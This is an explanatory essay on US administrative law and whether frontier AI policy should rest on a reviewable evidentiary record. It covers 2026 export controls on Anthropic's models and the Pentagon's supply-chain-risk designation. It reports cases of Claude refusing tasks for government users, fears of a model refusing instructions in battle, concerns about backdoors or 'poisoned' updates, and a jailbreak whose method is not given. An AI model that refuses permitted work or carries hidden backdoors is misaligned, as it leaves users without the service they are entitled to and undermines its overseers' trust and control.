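# Should AI safety policymaking be bound by a reviewable evidentiary record?

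## What does it mean to bind policy to a reviewable record?

In the United States, Congress passes statutes, but federal agencies write most of the detailed rules companies must follow, from limits on factory dust to standards for seatbelts. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for making these rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then explain its final choice, a process called notice and comment. Orbea and Froude write in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that agencies "must show their work." People harmed by a rule can sue, and judges then examine the administrative record, which is the evidence, comments and analysis the agency had before it when it decided.

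It is an open question whether policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, should carry the same duty, because governments can also act through statutes, presidential orders and instructions to single companies, most of which demand much less. An official under the duty would have to disclose the evidence for restricting a model, answer serious objections and accept that a court might overturn the decision if the reasons were inadequate. A private judgement about the model's dangers would not be enough. The weight of this burden depends on procedural details, many of which are set by judges rather than Congress.

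### From proposal to final rule

Section 553 of the Act, reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, lists the steps. An agency starts by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In the notice, the agency must cite its legal authority and set out either the terms of the proposed rule or the issues involved. Since 2023, it has also had to post a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words (Phillips and Moffa, 2026, *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*).

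Interested people, who may be companies, academics, campaign groups or private citizens, then send in written data, views or arguments. The agency does not have to hold a hearing for them. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, though agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone with an interest may also petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

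Congress asked for little more than that. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) describes the section's purpose as guaranteeing the public a chance to take part. Law professors Phillips and Moffa argue that Congress saw comments as a way to educate officials and expected any factual disputes to emerge later, in court. Judges also demanded little at first. Many upheld a rule if they could conceive of any facts that would support it, and they often refused to hear a challenge until the rule had caused someone a concrete injury.

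That changed in 1967, when the Supreme Court held in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* that drug companies could challenge a rule before the government enforced it against them. A court hearing such a case has no history of enforcement to look at, so it needs a file from the agency. The modern administrative record grew out of that need.

### Why the agency must disclose its data

Commenters can say little of use about evidence they have not seen. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) dealt with this problem in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973, reproduced on Justia). In August 1971, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed in. It adopted the limit that December, relying largely on a test at a Pennsylvania plant, but did not release the details of its testing until April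 1972.

A cement company gave those details to an engineer, Ralph Striker. EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton, but Striker concluded that the sampling was faulty and that the true figure was about 0.404. If he was right, the plant that EPA cited as proof that the limit was achievable would have exceeded it. The court sent the matter back so that EPA could consider his analysis. EPA added the analysis to the file but did not respond to it, and the court sent the matter back again.

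The judges in *Portland Cement* held that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes it, and may not rest the rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency" (quoted in Brooker 2020). But section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act does not expressly mention technical data. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop adding procedures to those in the Act. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, later wrote that the *Portland Cement* doctrine had a "shaky legal foundation," and Brooker notes that some academics agree. The D.C. Circuit has continued to apply the doctrine. If Congress wanted an AI regulator to publish its test methods, it would be safer to write that duty into a statute than to rely on courts to keep applying *Portland Cement*.

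### What makes a comment significant

An agency has to answer only significant comments, meaning those that could change the rule if they were right. In *Portland Cement*, the D.C. Circuit said that a commenter who points out a mistake in a sampling operation must also show why the mistake might have affected the result. Striker's analysis easily met this threshold because it identified an error and showed that the recalculated figure fell on the other side of the legal limit.

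The agency can still reject such a comment. EPA could have defended its sampling, or conceded the error and pointed to its second test, at a plant in Oregon, but it had to respond. The number of comments for or against a rule matters much less than it would in a vote, and a single technical submission can weaken a rule more than thousands of letters of protest.

### Why only the reasons given at the time count

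Judges will not uphold an agency's decision on arguments that its lawyers first raise in court, even if those are better than the ones its officials relied on. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while their plans to reorganise it were before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The SEC denied them the benefit of those shares on the ground that court precedents forbade such dealing. The Court found that the precedents did not forbid it, and declined to uphold the order on any other basis.

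The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time justifying it from the statute and its own experience with reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Murphy explained that a court that supplied its own better reason would be taking over a decision Congress had given to the agency. The principle therefore protects agencies as well as restraining them, because an agency that loses because it lacked a good reason can often reissue its decision with one.

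The companion principle, that judges review the whole record and normally nothing else, comes mainly from the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a public park in Memphis without giving findings, although federal statutes allowed this only where no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. When residents sued, the government produced sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit to show that he had considered the matter properly. The justices dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review of the full record before the Secretary when he decided. If that record did not reveal his reasons, the trial court could call the officials to testify. Justice Marshall called for a "searching and careful" inquiry but added that judges may not substitute their own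 judgement for the agency's.

### The airbag case

The usual answer to how good the reasons have to be comes from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety in which the agency was removing a rule rather than imposing one.

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, meaning airbags and self-fastening belts, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, successive Secretaries imposed, amended, suspended and reimposed a requirement to install them. The 1977 version required carmakers to phase in either device between model years 1982 and 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the responsible agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent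 some 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In 1981 a new Secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and NHTSA revoked the requirement. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and it would not impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit. State Farm and other insurers sued.

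All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in at least one respect. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA itself still considered effective. "Not one sentence" of its explanation discussed that option. In court, the industry's lawyers offered reasons against an airbag mandate, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The justices refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had never given them. NHTSA had also failed to explain properly why it rejected nondetachable belts.

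The Court split 5–4 on the detachable belts. The majority accepted NHTSA's doubts about the surveys, in which belt use had more than doubled, because the drivers surveyed were not typical. But it found that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone detaches it. Since 20% to 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, many of them might leave the new ones attached. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate, "while by no means a model."

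Justice White's majority opinion contains the test that courts still use. A rule is normally arbitrary and capricious, and so unlawful, if:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it left an important aspect of the problem wholly out of account;
- its explanation contradicts the evidence it had;
- its choice is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it.

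Lawyers call this hard-look review, in which a court checks that the agency considered the relevant evidence and alternatives and explained its choice rationally. NHTSA failed mainly because it did not consider the airbag option. The justices allowed agencies to act, or decline to act, under serious uncertainty, but required them to explain the evidence they do have rather than just recite the words "substantial uncertainty." They also applied the same standard to repealing a rule as to making one, so a future administration that wanted to abolish a frontier AI rule would have to defend a record too.

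The Court sent the question back to NHTSA rather than ordering airbags itself. The Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a later Department of Justice brief. Review had led to the policy's return, but it took effect about five years later than it would have under the 1977 rule.

### What happens when an agency loses

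Under section 706 of the APA, courts must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that fails review. They usually do this through vacatur, a court order that cancels the rule. A court may also remand the matter, sending it back to the agency for more work. Sometimes judges remand without vacatur and leave the rule in force in the meantime, typically because the defect looks repairable and cancelling the rule would be disruptive. A court can also stay a rule, suspending it while the lawsuit continues. People who want more regulation can also use section 706 to ask a court to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

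A remand can quickly turn into a defeat for an agency, as it did with an SEC rule on companies buying back their own shares. Phillips and Moffa recount that the SEC received 183 distinct comments, held 20 meetings and published 179 pages of justification and replies. In October 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, nevertheless found that the SEC had failed to answer comments and to analyse costs and benefits properly. The court remanded the rule and gave the SEC 30 days to repair it. The SEC did not do so, and the court vacated the rule in December.

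The Supreme Court explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) that an agency has two options after a remand. It can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but it cannot add new reasons to the old decision.

### How strict review has been since

The wording of the test has changed little since 1983, but judges vary in how strictly they apply it. The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* describes a history of repeated cycles, and the Supreme Court's recent cases fit that description.

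The Supreme Court was lenient in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Willamette Law Online's *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must review its limits on media ownership every four years and consider the effects on competition, local content, diversity of viewpoint and ownership by women and minorities. The FCC relaxed several limits, predicting that this would probably not harm ownership by women and minorities. The evidence was thin, but the FCC had repeatedly asked for data and commenters had supplied little, and the justices unanimously found its judgement within a "zone of reasonableness." The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021) describes the opinion as an unremarkable restatement of basic principles. Still, the opinion matters for any new technology because it makes clear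 that an agency that looks for evidence and finds little may still act on a reasonable prediction.

Three years later, a narrow Supreme Court majority was far less forgiving in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had designed a single plan for 23 states to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, and it chose the controls at the point where further spending would bring little additional improvement. Commenters warned that this point might shift if some states dropped out. Courts then suspended EPA's action against 12 states, which removed them from the plan. EPA had added a clause to keep the plan in force for the remaining states, but it had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective for a smaller group. Five justices considered this a failure to give a reasoned response and stayed the plan. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters,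 replied that the number of states made no difference to the controls because EPA had derived them from nationwide industry data. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that one unanswered comment can stop a large rule.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court turned back towards deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, but the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the environmental study did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that might follow. No justice voted to uphold the D.C. Circuit's decision, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies. The statute in that case requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not require any particular outcome, so lower courts might not give safety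 rules the same degree of deference.

The Supreme Court addressed a separate question, how courts should interpret statutes, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided the day after *Ohio*. The ruling ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that review of an agency's policymaking and fact-finding remains deferential. So if a regulator relied on an old statute to control AI models, a court would decide without deference whether the statute gave it that power. The court would still apply *State Farm* to decide whether the regulator had good enough evidence that the models were dangerous.

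Agencies often lose in the lower courts. Phillips and Moffa report that in one study of appeals decisions from 1996 to 2006, individual judges voted against the agency in about 36% of challenges for arbitrariness. In Moffa's own sample of challenged EPA rules from 1972 to 2022, about 45% failed. These figures cover only disputes that went to court, so they overstate the risk to an ordinary rule, but they may not overstate it for a rule with billions of dollars at stake. Critics blame the prospect of such losses for ossification, the slowing or abandonment of rulemaking because procedure and litigation make it burdensome. A separate concern is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

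### Which decisions owe a record

Rules are only one of the ways in which a government acts, and the duties differ sharply between them.

| Type of action | Public comment beforehand? | Record for a court to review? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agency rule | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes |
| Agency order to one company | Usually not | Yes, where the order is open to review |
| Agency guidance | Not under section 553 | Only if a court treats it as a final decision |
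| Presidential order | No | No |
| Statute | No | No |

An order to a single company needs no public comment, but the agency must still be able to show its reasons. *Chenery* and *Overton Park* both concerned individual decisions of this kind. Some statutes also require a trial-like hearing. In the 1947 *Chenery* decision, the Supreme Court also left agencies largely free to choose between general rules and case-by-case orders, because some problems are too new or too varied for a general rule. That freedom is attractive to a regulator in a fast-moving field, but choosing orders over rules reduces public participation.

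An agency issues guidance to tell companies how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. Guidance is not binding on its own, so Congress exempted it from the comment procedure. Companies may still feel obliged to follow it.

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so an executive order requires neither comments nor a record. Judges can still decide whether the order violates a statute or the Constitution, and an agency that carries it out through a binding rule has to follow the ordinary procedure. Congress has the most freedom. Judges uphold ordinary economic legislation if they can conceive of a rational basis for it, which is close to the test they once applied to agency rules. They examine laws that burden speech much more closely. The APA does not apply to state governments, whose agencies follow their own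 states' procedural laws.

Even a binding federal rule may escape notice and comment. The main exemptions in section 553 are:

- rules involving a military or foreign affairs function;
- matters of agency management or personnel, and of public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts, which take in many of the conditions that government sets when it spends money;
- interpretative rules, general statements of policy, and rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice;
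- cases of good cause, where the agency finds that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and gives its reasons.

An agency may also skip publishing the notice if the rule applies only to named people who have received the notice. In urgent cases, agencies often rely on good cause to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments.

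Rules exempt from notice and comment are still subject to judicial review. If someone challenges an emergency rule, the agency must show that it acted rationally on whatever record it had. Congress must expressly remove that check, as it did for most export-control decisions in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempts these decisions from both the APA's comment procedure and its judicial review provisions, so the Commerce Department can require a licence to export advanced AI chips without going through either.

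## What record supports US frontier AI policy now?

Since 2024 the federal government has acted on frontier AI mainly through procedures that require little public evidence. Of the six actions in the table, only the first began as a proposal open to public comment, and it never became a final rule.

| Action | Legal basis | Evidence made public | Public comments | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
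| Reporting proposal, September 2024 | Defense Production Act | Reasons given in the proposal | Yes | Yes, had it become final |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | Reasons given with the rule | Only after it was issued | Very limited |
| Supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Two procurement statutes | Internal file, released in litigation | No | Yes |
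| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Presidential authority | No benchmark or framework | No | Very limited |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act and regulations | None | No | Very limited |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None stated | None | No | No order to challenge |

### Two rules that did not last

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it regularly. President Biden had ordered it to collect these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The rule would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives as the previous federal threshold. Developers would have had to report their safety test results and how they protected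 a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce took comments for 30 days. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no court ever reviewed the evidence for the proposal.

Commerce took a faster route with the AI Diffusion rule, issuing it as an interim final rule in the last week of Biden's presidency and inviting comments only afterwards, though most companies had until May to comply. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful models. Shortly before the May deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). But it only stopped enforcing the rule. In June 2026, Reddie's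 *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* still described the licence requirement for weights as unenforced rather than repealed.

Commerce could abandon a rule covering the world's trade in AI chips with an announcement. That freedom is unusual, since NHTSA had to defend its reversal in the airbag case in court.

### An executive order with an unpublished framework

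In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading US AI developer, announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Such models can find and exploit software flaws far faster than defenders can patch them. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects other systems to catch up, including some whose makers will not restrict their use (*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The government wanted to see such models before attackers did.

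On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to design a classified benchmark for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models." The NSA has the final say. The agencies also had to create a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials and developers choose together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order created a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

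The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding it. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations have early access to models, although the government has published no criteria for choosing those organisations. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its assessments.

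Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a published test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have for decades stated public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Protecting a benchmark does not explain why developers cannot know how long a review may last, or hospitals and universities how to qualify for early access.

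Court review is unlikely to fill the gap. The President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a developer that joins a voluntary scheme would struggle to find a binding decision to challenge.

### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This kind of letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a named company, without rulemaking. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and it does not publish them.

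This letter went much further. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, including people in the United States and its own staff. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order became what Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls a global kill switch.

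The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but disagree about how much it mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak on Fable. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were then a last resort. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

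An independent reader cannot settle this because the technical evidence is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work was handled elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. If the evidence exists in written form, CAISI probably holds it, and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its findings.

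Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Commerce could therefore impose a worldwide restriction with less internal scrutiny than it might give to one company's request to ship a single product.

The security case for acting quickly is still strong. If Sacks was right, anyone with a Fable account might have obtained working attack tools that weekend, and a public proposal describing the problem would have drawn attention to it. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who question the order on several legal points, accept that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might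 have done the same.

That argument justifies immediate action and some secrecy about the jailbreak, but it does less to explain why the order covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose, or why it applied only to Anthropic. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other available models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so Commerce could have explained itself to Congress without telling attackers anything.

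On June 26 Lutnick wrote in a second letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1. De Mooy notes that customers had lost a critical supplier without published criteria or a defined way to get it back.

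### How far the export-control exemption reaches

The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the APA, so Commerce did not have to propose the restriction, answer comments or compile a record for a judge to examine under *State Farm*. The exemption makes sense in its usual setting, because a public proposal to restrict a chip would give foreign buyers time to stockpile it. Similarly, attackers could exploit a jailbreak during a comment period. But once Anthropic had switched the models off, delaying the explanation no longer protected anyone from that risk.

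Commerce must still comply with the Act itself despite the exemption. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter cited as authority a section of the Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, which allows interim controls, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The four members of Congress argued that the emerging technologies section has its own interagency and public notice process, and asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce did not follow at least the interagency part. Commerce could reply that its power to impose interim controls lets it act before completing that process, but no court has decided whether it does.

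It is also unclear whether the Act covers what Commerce was trying to control. Export rules have long applied to technology that crosses a border, but the weights of Fable and Mythos never left Anthropic's servers. Foreign users only sent questions and received answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably have been unnecessary if the power already existed. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory at least plausible, even though he filed a brief for Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. He points to the regulations' definition of "technology", which is broad enough that it might include dangerous information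 in a model's answers.

A company can raise some of these questions in court, but only on narrow grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese textile company could not use the APA to challenge its place on an export blacklist. The company could still argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, but the judges thought that argument unlikely to succeed. Companies can also bring constitutional claims.

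Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, tried this route. The US company, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to vacate the order, and MLex, in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), summarised its claim that the government had gone beyond the export statute. That claim concerns whether Commerce had the power to act, so a judge might rule for Legion without deciding whether the jailbreak was dangerous, which is the issue a reviewable record would have brought out. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

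### GPT-5.6 and informal pressure

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned a general launch but said it was limiting access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed the company to release the model broadly.

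This restriction left even less of a record than the letter to Anthropic. The government issued no order, cited no statute and published no finding about what GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process, and it may have seen advantages in cooperating. But it also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress argues that the export order served as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this reading. He said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

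Courts review decisions, so when a company complies with a government request, neither the company nor its customers and competitors have a decision to challenge. The less formal the government's method, the weaker the record and the harder it is to demand a better one. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would write emergency powers over AI models into statute.

### Two courts and one supply-chain risk

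Judges have examined the government's evidence in only one of these disputes. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses." On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

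On February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Later that month, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended these measures, noting that the government had never applied this label to a domestic company.

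Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic could challenge a designation under the older statute, section 3252 of title 10, in an ordinary trial court under the APA, but challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

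#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case for Anthropic on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She called the administrative record "slim." The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation.

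Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lin found nothing in the file to explain how this could happen. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access or change a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government then shifted to the concern that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as its main reason for singling out the company.

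Lin also examined how officials had reached the decision. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to discuss the alternatives in his notices to Congress. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives, and the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement powers to stop buying Claude. In court, the government argued that those powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned that concern. The justices in the airbag case had similarly dismissed arguments that NHTSA never made. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from Michael.

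She applied the four-part *State Farm* test and concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Judges may look beyond the record for signs of bad faith, and Lin admitted an email that Michael had sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on March 4, the day after the designation. "I think we are very close here," he wrote about the contract. Lin said she would have reached the same result without the email. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

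The government asked Lin to send the decision back without cancelling it. She refused because the errors were substantive and because the government had shown no harm from more than five months under her earlier injunction. She vacated the designation and left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

#### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The department was therefore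 unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended."

This concern is serious even if Anthropic is not hostile. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not refuse an instruction during a battle, and testing cannot anticipate every instruction. A supplier with strong views about how its product is used may train the next version to refuse more. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement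 during an armed conflict.

The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin described an episode in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. On the overseas operation, Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software supplier, and that before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority treated such refusals and doubts as evidence of risk in themselves.

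The wider definition in the 2018 Act explains part of the difference, since the government did not have to portray Anthropic as an adversary. How closely the judges reviewed the decision explains some of the rest. Lin compared dates, followed the government's changing explanations and asked what was missing from the file. The majority accepted the department's prediction once it found facts that could support it, and it treated balancing the risks from a new technology as the Secretary's responsibility.

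The judges also disagreed about fair procedure. The 2018 Act normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but lets an agency postpone both for urgent national security reasons. The majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to object. Lin found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the formal determination, dated March 3, only on March 19, ten days after it sued. Litigation at least got that document disclosed, while nothing comparable has been disclosed about the jailbreak in June.

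Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic came within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association warns of greater uncertainty for every contractor. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading.

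On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive," according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, even though Lin has cancelled the one Hegseth made under section 3252.

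## What would the record for a frontier model rule contain?

A hypothetical rule can help show what a full record on frontier models would contain, since neither the June letter to Anthropic nor the supply-chain designation began with a public proposal. Suppose Congress tells an agency to reduce catastrophic risks from AI while taking costs into account, and the agency proposes minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the written procedures developers use to assess and reduce those risks. The agency would need the new statute because courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over questions of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that federal agencies could not run an approval scheme for AI models without new legislation.

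The proposed rule covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the FRONTIER Act also uses. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The developer of such a model would have to:

- test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tends to deceive or disobey the people using it;
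- state in advance which results would lead the company to add safeguards or delay release;
- publish a summary of the results before release;
- report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days.

The rule and the comments on it are hypothetical, but the research is real.

### The evidence the agency would need

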